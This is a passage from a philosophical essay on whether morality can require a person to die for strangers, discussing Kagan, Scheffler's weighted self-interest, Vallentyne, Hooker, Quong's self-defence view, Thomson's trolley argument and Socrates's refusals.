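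One could try to close that gap by adding up small losses. *Give Till It Hurts?* describes a dilemma that the philosopher James Fishkin noticed. A duty strong enough to make you save one life at a minor sacrifice becomes overwhelming when you apply it to millions of people in turn, but a duty weak enough to avoid this would let you leave someone to die rather than make a minor sacrifice. If each rescue takes a day you would otherwise have spent on yourself, 14,600 rescues take 40 years. If you had to make every one of them, morality has gradually required you to give up something close to your life.

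Many people will answer that at some point you may stop, because what you have already given up makes a difference. But even if they are wrong and we accept every step, the argument supports only giving up 14,600 days, a life's worth, to save 14,600 people. It doesn't support dying for two strangers, where you would give up 20 years for each person saved instead of one day.

### Kagan's challenge

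Kagan approaches the matter from the other side. He doesn't look for an obvious case in which you must die. He asks what could justify your *not* having to. Almost everyone believes there is a limit to what morality can demand, and most philosophers, he says, simply assume it. He thinks that an intuition isn't an adequate justification, and that anyone who defends the ordinary view has three things to explain:

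- why you may sometimes refuse to do what would be best;
- why you may not always refuse, since you must save the child in the pond;
- why you may make the sacrifice even when you don't have to.

Kagan argues that the usual defences can't explain all at once why you may refuse to die for strangers, why you may choose to die for them, and why you must still save a child from a pond when it would only dirty your trousers. David Heyd, who wrote a book on supererogation in 1982, suggested that reasons to pursue your own ends and reasons to promote general welfare can't be compared in strength, so you may act on either. That would explain why you may refuse to die and why you may agree to, but it would also allow you to leave the child in the pond to keep your trousers clean. Thomas Nagel thought that the two kinds of reason can be compared, and that your own are often stronger. That would explain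 why you needn't die, but it is then hard to see how you could be right to choose death, since you would be acting against the stronger reason.

Heyd also compared requiring someone to work ceaselessly for others with punishing an innocent man for the general good. Kagan replies that you can have a duty to make a sacrifice even if it would be wrong for society to impose it on you. In the rescue case, you might have a duty to leave the boat to save two strangers even if nobody may throw you into the sea.

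In *The limits of morality*, Kagan (1989) develops this into a general argument for consequentialism. He starts from the claim that every plausible view recognises a reason to promote the good. Eriksson (1991), in a Swedish discussion of the argument, explains that this reason always applies, even when other reasons outweigh it. Kagan infers that you must do the most good unless something exempts you. He argues that only the cost to you could do so, since nothing else would explain why you must save the child but needn't die. He examines several versions of this appeal to cost and rejects them. Eriksson reports one difficulty. Suppose you may let a stranger die because saving him would cost you a million kronor. If the cost alone makes this permissible, it is hard to see why you may not murder a stranger to inherit a million, since you lose the same amount by refraining. Anyone who appeals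 to cost must therefore also explain why costs justify letting people die but not killing them.

This is a serious challenge, but it supports act consequentialism only if there can be no exemption without a justification. Hurka notes that this assumption is disputable. Kagan's opponents can reply that they are more certain that you needn't die for two strangers than they are of any theory about why. *Intuitions and the Demands of Consequentialism* contrasts Kagan with Brad Hooker, who gives such intuitions more weight, and concedes that Kagan's side begs the question unless it has an independent reason to discount them. The paper finds that reason in work by experimental philosophers, and draws on neuroscience for evidence on how intuitions arise.

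Even if that evidence is good, it is difficult to use it against only some moral intuitions. The belief that you must save the drowning child is also an intuition, and so ultimately is the belief that a stranger's good matters as much as your own. A consequentialist who rejects all moral intuitions has nothing left to argue from. She has to show that the intuition about dying is less reliable than the ones she uses, and it doesn't seem enough that nobody has yet explained it to Kagan's satisfaction.

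### The bomb and the city

People who would let you save yourself rather than two strangers in the rescue case may hesitate when many strangers would die. In *The Altruism Puzzle*, Cahn (2013) asks whether he would be obliged to foil a plot to destroy a city with a bomb if only he could do it and he would die as a result. In replies to Cahn, Vallentyne denies that there is any general duty of this kind, while the philosopher James Sterba thinks that there clearly is.

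Abal reports Sterba's argument in detail. Sterba believes that we can answer a hard moral question by looking at our answers to related ones, and he offers several:

- We must make economic sacrifices for the poor, including distant people and future generations, and he thinks this leaves us entitled only to what we need for our basic needs.
- We must risk our lives for our country in a just war.
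- We may sometimes sacrifice one person to save others, for instance by diverting a runaway trolley from five people towards one.
- If a man is stuck in the mouth of a cave and the people behind him are about to drown, they may blow him up to get out, at least if he would drown as well. If his head is outside and he would otherwise live, the answer seems to depend largely on how many people are trapped.

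Abal agrees with Sterba that you must stop the bomb, but argues that this doesn't follow from the examples. None of the listed duties includes a duty to die, and Sterba gives no principle for deriving one from them. Someone can consistently accept that the trapped group may blow up the man in the cave but deny that he would have to blow himself up.

War comes closest, but Abal thinks it still differs in two ways. Citizens may owe military service in return for the benefits of living in their community, and nothing similar obliges Cahn. Soldiers also face a risk of death rather than certain death. Of the 1,143,500 Soviet soldiers at Stalingrad when the counter-offensive began, 154,885 (about 13.5 per cent) were killed or went missing. This second difference is weaker than it looks, because an average over more than a million men is a poor guide to the danger in the worst-placed units, and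 commanders sometimes give orders that hardly anyone could survive. If soldiers must obey such orders, the difference between risk and certainty can't matter much, as Hobbes's treatment of soldiers already suggested.

Abal offers two arguments of his own. One generalises from the man in the cave who will drown anyway. Abal argues that if your death benefits others and leaves you no worse off, because you are about to die anyway, you have no good reason to refuse. This is convincing, but it applies only when you have almost nothing to lose, so it doesn't cover Cahn's case or the rescue case.

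The other argument is more ambitious. It ranks several things by moral importance:

1. It is more important not to use an innocent person as a human shield than to save your own life.
2. Using one person as a shield isn't infinitely bad, so there is some number of innocent people whom it is more important not to kill as a side effect than it is not to use one person as a shield.
3. There is some larger number of people whom it is more important to save than it is not to kill that first number as a side effect. Most people accept something similar about the trolley, where saving five justifies killing one.
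4. So saving the larger number is more important than not using one person as a shield, which is more important than saving your own life.
5. So you must give your life if that is the only way to save the larger number.

The weak point is the assumption that all these comparisons belong on one scale. Suppose a bodyguard has agreed to take a bullet for her client. Her duty to protect him is more important than her own life. Saving fifty strangers from a fire may be more important than that duty, so that she ought to leave her client unguarded if she can rescue them safely. It doesn't obviously follow that she must die to save them, since she agreed to die for her client but not for them. If a duty outweighs your life for a reason unrelated to how much good is at stake, something else can outweigh the duty without outweighing your life. The ban on using human shields may well be a duty like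 this, since it concerns what you may do to another person rather than how much you must do for her.

Abal's conclusion may still be true. Many people will find it hard to believe that someone may refuse to die when only their death would save a city. But his conclusion is much weaker than act consequentialism. He says that you must die when the number of lives saved is large enough to justify deliberately killing an innocent person, and anyone who takes the ban on killing seriously will put that number far above two. So a person can hold that you must die to save the city but needn't die to save the two strangers. This view contradicts the claim that morality can never require death, without implying that the best act is always obligatory.

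### The demandingness objection

The objection to act consequentialism is strongest when the theory condemns someone who has already done an extraordinary amount. Sobel's *Understanding the Demandingness Objection* gives the example of Harriet Tubman, who escaped from slavery and then returned to Maryland 13 to 19 times to bring out 70 to 300 others. She had seizures from a head injury suffered while enslaved, and there were rewards for her capture. Yet she could probably have done a little more. She might have made one more journey, or gone to places where people were easier to reach instead of the area where her family lived. If so, she did less good than she could have, and act consequentialism implies that she acted wrongly. Objectors conclude that if the theory's standard makes even Tubman too selfish, the standard must be wrong.

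The theory requires you to die if you would lose 40 years of life but two strangers would gain 20.5 years each, because their combined gain of 41 years exceeds your loss by one. The people who benefit needn't be in danger. If your death would prevent enough headaches, their total badness would exceed the badness of your death, and the theory would require you to die to prevent them.

Some duties can require a person to die, though objectors sometimes suggest otherwise. Abal imagines soldiers who have all sworn to die for one another if necessary. A live grenade falls among them during an exercise, and the only man near enough to smother it runs away. The survivors can fairly reproach him, even though his duty was to die for them. The objection therefore has to be limited to sacrifices for people to whom you owe nothing in particular, but that is enough to cover the rescue case.

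Consequentialists often reply that their theory demands less in practice than it seems to. You know more about your own needs and those of your friends than about a stranger's, so you will often do most good close to home. People who give up everything for others also tend to burn out. And someone who calculates the best outcome every time will make mistakes, so she may do better to follow simpler rules that are modest enough for her to obey. These are sensible points about how to spend a career or an income, but Hurka answers that you don't need special knowledge to see that two lives are more than one, and you can't burn out from a sacrifice you make only once. A rule telling people to die for strangers might be useless because hardly anyone would follow it, but the theory would still imply that staying alive was wrong, which objectors deny. Other consequentialists make the theory less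 demanding by giving up the claim that you must always do what is best. For example, they may judge acts by the rules that it would be best for most people to accept. Sauchelli (2025), in *Rule Consequentialism and Demandingness*, examines whether two theories of that kind answer the objection.

A bolder reply separates wrongness from blame. An act consequentialist can treat blaming someone as one more act with good or bad effects. According to Sobel, Peter Singer and Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek argue that condemning someone like Tubman would do harm by putting people off trying to be moral at all, while praising her does good. In the same way, a consequentialist can say that you were wrong not to die for the strangers but that nobody should blame you. Your refusal is then a wrong that we excuse, which makes the theory much less harsh than it first appears.

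But this reply leaves part of the objection unanswered, because objectors said that you did nothing wrong, not only that you were free from blame, and the consequentialist still disagrees. The consequentialist's reason for withholding blame is also peculiar. When we excuse someone, we usually mean that she doesn't deserve reproach, but the consequentialist means that reproaching her wouldn't help. If a public scolding would shame a hundred other people into heroism, the consequentialist would have to favour it. Some philosophers also think that blame and wrongness are more closely connected than this reply allows. J. O. Urmson, writing about a soldier who throws himself on a grenade, held that his act can't be a duty, because nobody could have told him beforehand that he ought to do it or have reproached him afterwards for not doing it. On a view like his, an act that nobody could rightly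 hold against you isn't wrong. The consequentialist has to reject that connection, and can do so, but must then explain what it means to call your survival wrong, beyond the fact that a better outcome was available.

Other defenders question the motives behind the objection. People who can afford to help others gain a lot from believing that they needn't, and Hurka reports the charge that those who argue for limits may only be trying to justify their privileges. That suspicion is fair when a rich person argues about charity, but it is less plausible in the rescue case, where rich and poor alike stand to lose their lives. A defender could reply that everybody is biased, because everybody wants to live. But if our judgments simply followed our interest in survival, we would expect them to permit grabbing a bystander as a shield when our lives are in danger, and most people think that is wrong.

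### Whose losses count

Sobel makes a deeper criticism of the objection in *The Impotence of the Demandingness Objection*. In Sobel's example, Joe has two healthy kidneys and could live a decent but reduced life with one. Sally will die without one of them. Many people think that a theory is too demanding if it requires Joe to give up a kidney. But if a theory lets Joe refuse, Sally may be left to die, which is a greater loss than a kidney. Sobel asks why that theory isn't too demanding on her.

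The natural answer is that it demands nothing of Sally and merely permits other people not to save her. Sobel points out that this answer treats a loss that a theory requires as more important than an equal or larger loss that it allows. A consequentialist rejects that distinction, because she thinks a loss matters equally whether a theory requires it or allows it. So the objector already assumes that consequentialism is false when he decides which losses to count, rather than concluding that it is false from how much people lose. *The Demandingness Objection*, a chapter in an online introduction to utilitarianism, draws on Sobel in arguing that less demanding theories impose greater losses overall, and impose them on those least able to bear them. In the rescue case, you lose 40 years under act consequentialism, and the strangers lose 60 under a theory that lets you live. If only the size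 of the loss mattered, the strangers would have the stronger complaint.

Hurka takes Sobel to be saying that the objection that a morality demands too much is the familiar distinction between what you do and what you allow, under another name. He answers that it can't be, because a duty not to kill may be very demanding too. If you will die unless you kill someone, obeying the duty means allowing your own death, and we still count that death as a burden of the duty. He thinks only the duty's effects on you are relevant, simply because you are the one it applies to. He adds that Ross's theory, which combines a ban on killing with a duty to do good, is open to the complaint that it demands too much but not that it permits too much, so these must be different complaints.

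Hurka is right about that, but Sobel's main point still stands. Saying that only losses to the person who has the duty are relevant describes how objectors measure demands, but it doesn't explain why morality should care about demands measured that way. In his later chapter, Sobel imagines a theory that stops requiring people to hand over their own kidneys and instead requires other people to take them by force. By this measure the theory has become less demanding, because nobody now has a duty to give up anything, but it has hardly become better.

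Woollard offers a reason for counting the agent's losses separately: it should generally be reasonable to expect a person to choose to do what morality requires. This explains why your death matters in a way that the strangers' deaths don't, since only you have to choose to die. Sobel replies that this reason works only if you have much stronger reason to protect yourself than to help others, and if morality has to adapt to that fact. Someone might equally hold that we have very strong reasons to do whatever morality requires, however much we lose by it. He also asks about Sally, who may not steal Joe's kidney even though she will die without it. If it is unreasonable to expect Joe to give up a kidney, it is unclear why it is reasonable to expect Sally to give up her life. The obvious explanation is that taking a kidney is worse than failing to give one, but this relies on the distinction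 between doing and allowing, which the objection was supposed to avoid.

So it seems that the size of the sacrifice can't by itself be what is wrong with act consequentialism. But Sobel is arguing only against people who think it can. He sets aside a more modest version of the objection, in which the judgment that you needn't make the sacrifice is evidence against the theory, whatever explains why you needn't. Someone who is confident that you needn't die to give two strangers 20.5 more years of life each can reject act consequentialism on that ground alone. She still has to find out why you may refuse, and whether you could also refuse if your death would give those years to everyone in a city.

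## The view that you may save yourself

In 1958 the British philosopher J. O. Urmson imagined a squad of soldiers practising with live grenades. A grenade slips from one man's hand, and another soldier throws himself on it and saves the others. Moral theories had traditionally divided acts into duties, wrongs, and acts with no moral importance. Urmson thought the soldier's sacrifice fitted none of these categories. It clearly wasn't wrong, and it was morally important, but it wasn't a duty, since nobody could have demanded it of him. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Urmson's article began the debate about supererogatory acts in non-religious ethics.

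A heroic act can still be a duty. Urmson also considered a doctor who stays with his patients in a plague-ridden city when most doctors would flee. The doctor is a hero, but he is doing his duty, presumably because these people are his patients. Urmson doesn't describe the soldier as having a comparable responsibility for his comrades.

If Urmson is right, a soldier who dives for cover has done nothing wrong and needs no excuse. He still may not push another man onto the grenade, and he should shout a warning if he can. The example doesn't show how far the permission to save oneself extends, and someone who accepts it when a grenade threatens six soldiers might not accept it when a bomb threatens a crowded stadium.

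### Giving your own losses extra weight

In *The Rejection of Consequentialism*, Scheffler (1982) proposed an agent-relative permission to count your own good for more than anyone else's, up to some fixed multiple, which he later called M. If keeping something is worth *c* to you, and giving it up would bring other people a total gain of *G*, you may keep it as long as *G* is no more than M × *c*. Otherwise, you must give it up.

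If M is 10 and everyone's life is equally long and good, your life counts as ten lives when you are deciding whether to give it up. You may let up to ten strangers die, but you must die to save eleven. In the rescue case, where you have 40 years left and each stranger has 30, your 40 years count as 400. You may let 13 strangers die, since they lose 390 years in total, but not 14, who lose 420. If M is 1, you must make the same sacrifices that act consequentialism demands. Scheffler doesn't propose a value for M and says that any appearance of mathematical precision is artificial, so 10 is only an illustration.

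Only you, and perhaps people close to you, may favor your life in this way. If a passing sailor can save either you or the two strangers, he has no reason to give your life ten times the weight of a stranger's, so he must save the strangers.

This proposal yields all the verdicts that Kagan said a defender of the ordinary view must explain. You may refuse to die for two strangers. You must still pull the child out of the pond, because the loss of your trousers, even multiplied by ten, matters far less than a child's life. You may also choose to die for the two strangers, because you are allowed but not required to give your own losses extra weight.

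The view has more trouble with a hero who gives up 40 years of life so that a stranger can have 30. It lets you count your own years for more than other people's, but not for less, so it still implies that he acts wrongly. Thomas Hurka, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, suggests adding a permission to give your own good somewhat less weight than other people's. That would make the hero's choice permissible, but this second permission couldn't be based on the idea that people care more about their own lives.

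The formula may require Urmson's soldier to jump on the grenade. If the grenade would have killed him along with everyone else, he loses only a second or two of life by jumping, so *c* is almost nothing even when multiplied by ten. Abal would agree that he must jump, since he thinks people who are about to die anyway have no good reason to refuse. But if Urmson meant that nobody could demand the act even then, the formula doesn't support him.

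The formula also requires people to take quite large risks. With M at 10, a 9 per cent chance of dying counts as 0.9 of a life, so you must accept it to save one stranger for certain. Someone who meets ten such emergencies and does her duty every time has about a 61 per cent chance of dying. Hurka discusses a similar problem about repeated gifts to charity. One solution is to cap what anybody must give up in a lifetime, but a person who had reached the cap could let a child drown to save a dollar. Another is to increase M as a person sacrifices more. This would help the rescuer only if we count the risks she has taken as sacrifices, because after nine successful rescues she hasn't lost anything.

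M could also be larger for larger losses. Hurka imagines that you may avoid a headache unless others would gain five times as much, but may keep your legs or your life unless they would gain 20 or 30 times as much. He adds that there may be some losses, such as being tortured to death, that you never have to accept, however many people you would save. Scheffler leaves this possibility open too.

If every death were a loss of that kind, the survival claim would be true of rescues, and its defenders wouldn't have to say that morality stops applying. But small risks of death are a problem for this view. If nothing could outweigh your death, and a chance of death counts in proportion to its probability, then nothing could outweigh a one-in-a-million chance of dying either. You would be allowed to refuse to drive an injured child to hospital because you might crash. To avoid this, a defender has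 to treat certain death differently from a risk of death.

### Why your own life might count for more

Scheffler's justification begins with the fact that each of us has a personal point of view, from which our own projects and attachments matter far more than they would to an impartial observer. A woman who has spent twenty years building up a village school can know that another school does more good and still care more about hers. Scheffler calls this the independence of the personal point of view.

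An act consequentialist can take account of this fact by counting the distress the woman would feel if she had to abandon the school. But beyond that, her special concern for the school has no effect on what she may do. Scheffler thinks it is also reasonable to respond by letting people act on such concerns, within limits, even when something else would be better overall. He argues only that such a permission is one rational response to the kind of beings we are, and doesn't claim to have shown that the consequentialist's response is mistaken.

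Kagan objects that this explains why people would like to have a permission but not why they have one. The fact that people usually put their own lives first can't justify it, because the same reasoning would excuse any common fault. Scheffler says that his proposal grants the personal point of view "moral independence", but to Kagan this looks like another description of the permission, not a reason for it. Kagan also points out that a limited permission grants only partial independence. Many people care far more than ten times as much about their own lives as about a stranger's. If the permission rests on the strength of their concern, it is unclear why M should stop at 10, or anywhere. Scheffler admits that his argument doesn't rule out an egoist version of the permission, and he leaves the case against egoism to others.

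Scheffler's formula also doesn't fit his justification for it. He appeals to how much people care about their own lives, but the formula multiplies how much they would lose. It therefore gives very little protection to the old man who badly wants to live out his last painful months, because he would lose almost nothing by dying, and ten times that is still very little. If people's concern for their own lives is what matters, he should have as much protection as anyone.

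Kagan sketches two ways to repair the argument. One is that a duty always to promote the general good might not be a genuine duty, because most people could never find enough motivation to follow it. The other is that commitments and close relationships are valuable, and people could hardly have them if they had to abandon them whenever they could do more good elsewhere. He isn't sure that either can succeed. The value of close relationships also doesn't clearly explain why someone who has none may refuse to die for two strangers, though most people would let him refuse too.

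Hurka also reports proposals by Woollard and the philosopher Frances Kamm. Woollard argues that your body, time and belongings wouldn't really be yours if you had to give them up whenever someone else would gain slightly more. Kamm argues that people who always had to do what was best would matter only as means to the best outcome, not for their own sake. Hurka notes that one can ask of any such proposal whether it justifies the permission or just restates it in grander language. Woollard's proposal is perhaps the most promising for the rescue case. It doesn't depend on how much you love your life, and it explains why the permission covers your life in particular, since nothing is more clearly yours.

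### Who gains, and how much each of them gains

Scheffler's formula adds up the gains to everyone else. If preventing enough headaches could outweigh your life for an act consequentialist, preventing ten times as many could outweigh it under Scheffler's formula. Vallentyne rejects such adding up in his reply to Cahn's question about the bomb and the city.

Vallentyne imagines a city of 100,000 people whose futures are each worth 1 unit of well-being, while yours is worth 1,000. If you die to save them, they gain 100,000 units in total, a hundred times what you lose, so with M at 10 you would have to die. He thinks you wouldn't have to, because none of them gains nearly as much as you lose. He argues that you can have a general duty to die only if a significant number of people would each gain at least as much as you would lose.

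Comparing individuals avoids the problem with headaches but has another odd result. Suppose you have 40 years left and a million strangers have 39 years each. None of them gains as much as you lose, so you have no duty to die for them. Likewise, a young woman would never have to die for people slightly older than she is, no matter how many there were. One could soften the condition to require only that each person's gain be *comparable* to your loss, which would still exclude headaches.

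Vallentyne's other condition concerns fairness. He believes that each person is entitled to a fair share of resources, or of the chance of a good life, and that you have a duty to help others get their fair shares only when you have more than yours. On his view, you don't have to die to save people who have already had more than their fair share if dying would leave you with less than yours over your whole lifetime.

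That thought is attractive in the case of a poor man and a ship full of millionaires, but Vallentyne extends it to conclude that people who haven't yet had their fair share needn't make even small sacrifices to greatly benefit many innocent people. On this view, a poor man may let the child in the pond drown to keep his trousers dry. It seems better to say that unfairness reduces how much someone must give up without removing the duty altogether.

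Even when the conditions hold, Vallentyne expects a duty to die to be rare, because there is usually some other way to help people get their fair share. He allows for special duties that come from promises or past wrongs. He is also tempted to accept a duty to die in two extreme cases: when your future isn't worth living, and when you have already had your fair share and many people would each gain at least as much as you would lose. He doesn't commit to either, because both are in tension with the rest of his view.

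### Rules that people could learn to follow

Rule consequentialism offers a different reason why you may live. In the version Hooker defends, an act is right if it accords with the set of moral rules that would have the best consequences if a large majority of people, say 90 per cent, came to accept them. Accepting the rules means being motivated by them, not just agreeing with them, and instilling that motivation takes teaching, time and money.

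Hooker counts the burden of teaching a rule against that rule. A rule that told everyone to die whenever they could save two strangers would be very hard to teach, and many people would break it anyway. If a milder rule would do more good once we include the burden of teaching it, then the milder rule determines what is right, and you do nothing wrong by staying alive. The theory explains this permission without giving your life any special weight.

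It may not give this result, because a rule may do a lot of good even if most people break it, a possibility Hurka raises. Suppose that there are 1,000 emergencies in which one person could die to save two. If a demanding rule persuades 30 per cent of these people to do it, 300 rescuers die and 600 strangers live, a net gain of 300 lives. If a milder rule leaves the choice open and 5 per cent volunteer, 50 die and 100 live, a net gain of 50. The demanding rule is better by 250 lives, unless the burdens of teaching it outweigh that gain. So whether you may save yourself depends on how hard it is to teach people to give up their lives.

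Even if the milder rule has better consequences, this seems the wrong kind of reason for it. When we say that the soldier needn't have jumped on the grenade, we don't usually mean that teaching everybody to do so would take too long. But Hooker's rule consequentialism can let you refuse to save strangers without also letting you kill them, because a rule against killing innocent people is much easier to teach than a rule about dying for them. This advantage will matter below.

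### If your life counts for more, why may you not kill to keep it?

Scheffler's original proposal had no such protection. It compared what you would lose with what others would lose, whether or not you caused their loss. It therefore faces the problem shown by the example of the million kronor. In Kagan's version, if you may keep $10,000 instead of spending it to save a stranger, it seems you may also kill your rich uncle to inherit $10,000.

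The result is worse when your life is at stake. With M at 10, your death counts as ten deaths, so you could kill up to ten bystanders to stay alive. In the threat case, you could shoot the stranger even if the gunman demanded nine more victims. Act consequentialism would require you to die rather than kill even two people. Scheffler wanted to make consequentialism less demanding, but he also unintentionally made it more permissive about murder.

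He replies in an essay added to the revised edition of his book. He first denies that the two choices about $10,000 involve the same sacrifice. People usually mind losing money they have more than failing to gain the same amount. Someone who murders his uncle for the $10,000 may also suffer horror, self-loathing, the loss of his friends and a long prison sentence. He therefore loses little or nothing by refraining, and may even benefit.

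This is a reasonable answer about inheritances. A critic may complain that it favours psychopaths, who feel no horror or remorse, though Scheffler replies that a person can damage his own life without feeling that he has. But the answer is much weaker when you kill to save your life. Suppose that remorse and prison would destroy half the value of your remaining 40 years. By shooting the stranger you keep the equivalent of 20 good years, which count as 200, while she loses 30. The formula would forbid the killing only if remorse and prison left you with the equivalent of less than three good years.

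Scheffler next argues that a general practice of killing for personal advantage would be disastrous, whereas a general practice of keeping one's money isn't nearly as bad. That is true, but no single killing has all those consequences. To use this point, he would have to judge rules instead of individual acts, much as Hooker does, and he recognises that this would need much more argument.

Scheffler's other suggestion, which he calls the no-harm version, is to change the permission so that it no longer covers harming people. You could still give your own interests extra weight when deciding whether to help, but you couldn't harm anyone to serve them unless doing so produced the best available outcome. He defends this version by arguing that a ban on harming people is easier to teach and obey than a duty to prevent harm, and that it fits our ordinary ideas about who is responsible for what.

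The no-harm version handles the rich uncle case, at least if his death wouldn't be for the best, but it doesn't reliably protect the stranger in the threat case. If you have 40 years left and she has 30, shooting her produces the better outcome, so the ban doesn't apply. You may also kill her to save yourself and one other person. Anyone who thinks it is wrong to kill an innocent woman because she has ten fewer years left than you needs a stronger restriction.

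Hurka thinks that a view with agent-relative permissions has to include a deontological duty not to kill, or it will allow too much. Scheffler was reluctant to include such duties because he found them hard to explain. They forbid you to commit one murder even to prevent five others, and if murder is so bad, it is puzzling that you may not reduce the number of murders.

Adding the duty doesn't by itself explain why a sacrifice on your part should count against saving lives but not against refraining from killing. One answer is that the sacrifice counts against both, but the duty not to kill is much stronger. Hurka supposes that killing an innocent person is permissible only if it saves at least 100 others, and that your own life counts as much as ten lives. You could then never kill someone just to save yourself. But it might be permissible to kill one person to save yourself and 90 others,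 though not to save 91 strangers.

Many philosophers would reject even that. They think your own survival gives you no extra reason to kill, so to justify killing, you must save as many lives as anybody else would have to. Woollard's argument about ownership provides one way to defend this view. On that argument, you may refuse to give up your life because it belongs to you. This permission can consistently exclude taking the bystander's life, since that life belongs to her.

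### An innocent person falling towards you

One kind of killing makes this division harder to maintain. In Public Ethics Radio's *Jon Quong on Self-Defense* (2012), the philosopher Jonathan Quong discusses an example from Robert Nozick. Someone has pushed a man off a great height, and he is falling towards you. If he lands on you, he will survive but you will die. You have a ray gun and can vaporise him first, and many people think you may do so.

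Ordinary self-defence doesn't explain this. A murderer loses his right not to be killed because of what he is trying to do, but the falling man isn't doing anything and may even be unconscious. Quong compares him to a boulder, which can't violate anyone's rights, and concludes that he keeps his own right to life. You may kill him anyway, Quong argues, because morality lets you give your own life more weight than it has from an impartial point of view. On his view, this permission justifies killing someone as well as failing to save him.

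If that is right, neither you nor the falling man has done wrong, and he may fire back if he also has a ray gun. Hurka adds that on this kind of account a third party may not help either of you by killing the other. Quong gives a more realistic example, in which a careful driver's car skids on ice towards a pedestrian. He thinks the pedestrian may kill the driver if she has no other way to survive, but he denies that the driver has lost any rights by driving to work. If the driver had lost his right to life, an onlooker could side with the pedestrian but not with him.

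Quong's permission doesn't cover every killing that would save your life, and he agrees that you may not grab a bystander and use her as a shield. Following the philosopher Warren Quinn, he distinguishes removing a danger that someone presents from using someone to survive. Killing the falling man only removes a danger, because you would be safe if he weren't there. Shielding yourself with the bystander uses her, since you would die without her. Quong holds that using someone in this way is much worse, and that your special concern for your own life doesn't justify it.

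This gives the right answer about the shield, though it is less clear about the gunman's victim, since he might not have threatened you at all if she hadn't been there. Hurka also points out that people often explain the wrong of using a bystander by saying that you intend her death as a means to your own survival, but you intend the falling man's death as a means to this too. Quong has to rely on the difference between removing someone and exploiting them, and some philosophers don't believe that this difference matters so much. They argue that neither the falling man nor the bystander has done anything to lose their right to life, so you may not kill either.

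A permission of this kind should also have a limit. Even if your life outweighs your duty not to kill one falling man, it may not outweigh your duty not to kill twenty climbers who are roped together and falling on you. People who think you may vaporise all twenty, or any number, probably don't believe that the extra weight of your life justifies it.

### Turning a trolley onto yourself

The American philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson argued that the permission to save yourself can help explain why you may not kill. Her argument concerns a runaway trolley that is about to kill five workmen. You can use a switch to turn the trolley onto a side track, where it will kill one. Most people think you may turn it, and for many years Thomson did too.

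In 2008 Thomson changed her mind after considering a version with a third option. You can do nothing, turn the trolley to the right and kill the one workman, or turn it to the left, where you are standing. Thomson assumes that you needn't kill yourself to save the five, but she also thinks you may not turn the trolley onto the workman. Kamm (2013), in *Who Turned the Trolley?*, quotes her principle that if a person, A, wants to do a good deed and can make the necessary sacrifice himself, he "may do that good deed only if A pays the cost himself". On this principle, if you aren't willing to give up your own life, you must let the five die.

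Thomson then returns to the original version, in which you can't turn the trolley onto yourself. If you wouldn't have done so even if you could, she argues, you can't decently think yourself entitled to force on the workman a sacrifice that you would refuse to make. If you would have, the workman still hasn't agreed to die, and you may do nothing instead. So in either case you may not turn the trolley. If she is right, you may refuse to make a sacrifice but may not then force it on somebody else.

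Shaver (2011) replies in *Thomson's Trolley Switch* that Thomson has confused a fault in your character with a fault in your act. Suppose you could save five people by blackening a stranger's toenail, but you are too selfish to have given up your own toenail to save them. You may be wrong to feel entitled to blacken hers, but you should still do it. A president who dodged the draft may be a hypocrite if he introduces one, but whether the country needs a draft doesn't depend on his past. Shaver also notes that an unwilling bystander could hand the switch to somebody who *would* have died for the five. If the willing person may then turn the trolley, it is hard to believe that the first bystander's unwillingness ever made it wrong to turn it toward the workman.

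He finds the other half of the argument no better. The workman hasn't consented, but people who think you may turn the trolley always knew that. They think it is worse for five people to die.

Thomson's three-option version is more persuasive than the conclusion she draws from it. When you could turn the trolley onto yourself, something seems wrong with sending it at the workman instead. Shaver disagrees even about this case. He ranks turning it onto yourself as best, turning it onto the workman as second best and doing nothing as worst. If you may decline the best option, he sees no reason why you must choose the worst. His ranking looks right if we count only deaths, but it leaves out the workman's complaint that you saved five people by killing him when you could have sacrificed yourself.

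Shaver also considers a version of the argument that doesn't depend on what you would have been willing to do. Perhaps you may impose a harm on someone else if you would have had a duty to suffer it yourself, but not if suffering it would have been supererogatory. This explains why you may blacken the stranger's toenail but not kill the workman. Shaver objects that nobody has explained why your own duty to suffer a harm should affect whether you may impose it on others. If you needn't die for the five because you may give your own life extra weight, it is unclear why that permission, which concerns only you and your life, should protect the workman.

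The principle also gives him too little protection when there are more people on the track. With M at 10, you must die if that is the only way to save eleven people. The principle would then let you kill someone else to save eleven when your own death wouldn't save them. A surgeon with eleven dying patients could kill a healthy visitor for his organs if her own were unsuitable. Almost everyone who believes in a duty not to kill will find that appalling, so the duty must come from something about the person you would be killing, and not just from your permission to stay alive.

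## The view that you must die rather than kill the innocent

The surgeon may not kill her healthy visitor for his organs, and most people would say the same if she were one of the dying patients herself. When a member of the public asked whether choosing to stay alive is ever inexcusable, Taliaferro (2012) gave a similar example. He thought that if you need a new heart, you may not save yourself by killing an innocent person who doesn't want to die, even if that is the only way to get one. He also thought you may not take a life preserver from a swimmer who owns it, which he called murder. But if you and a companion are running from a grizzly bear, he thought we might well understand if you simply ran faster.

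These verdicts come from the belief that you may not do certain things to another person even to stay alive, not from adding up lives. That belief is much older than consequentialism.

### Socrates and Aristotle

In 404 BC a group of oligarchs known as the Thirty took power in Athens. They ordered Socrates and four other men to bring in Leon of Salamis to be executed. The other four went to fetch Leon, but Socrates went home. In *Apology*, Plato's version of the speech Socrates made at his trial five years later, Socrates says that he "cared not a straw for death" and feared only doing wrong. He thought he might have been killed for refusing if the Thirty had not soon lost power. He also tells the jury that he was once the only presiding official to oppose an illegal trial, while the crowd shouted at him and speakers stood ready to have him arrested. He says, in the Perseus Digital Library's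 translation, that he ran the risk rather than join in an injustice "through fear of imprisonment or death".

Socrates's refusal didn't save Leon, because the others fetched him anyway. An act consequentialist would count this heavily against refusing. If Leon was going to die whatever Socrates did, refusing only put a second life in danger, unless it set an example that did some good later. The philosopher Bernard Williams described a similar choice in 1973, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy retells. A chemist named George can take a job developing chemical and biological weapons, which he thinks is wrong. If he refuses, a keener chemist will take the job and develop the weapons faster. According to consequentialism, George should accept. He and Socrates both think they are responsible for their own actions in a way that they aren't responsible for what other people will do if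 they refuse.

In Plato's *Crito*, Socrates is in prison awaiting execution, and his friend Crito offers to help him escape. Socrates answers that what matters is living well, not merely living, and that we must never do wrong, even to people who have wronged us. He then argues that escaping would wrong the city by breaking his agreement to obey its laws, so he stays and dies. Few modern readers think that an innocent man must submit to execution, and Hobbes didn't think so either.

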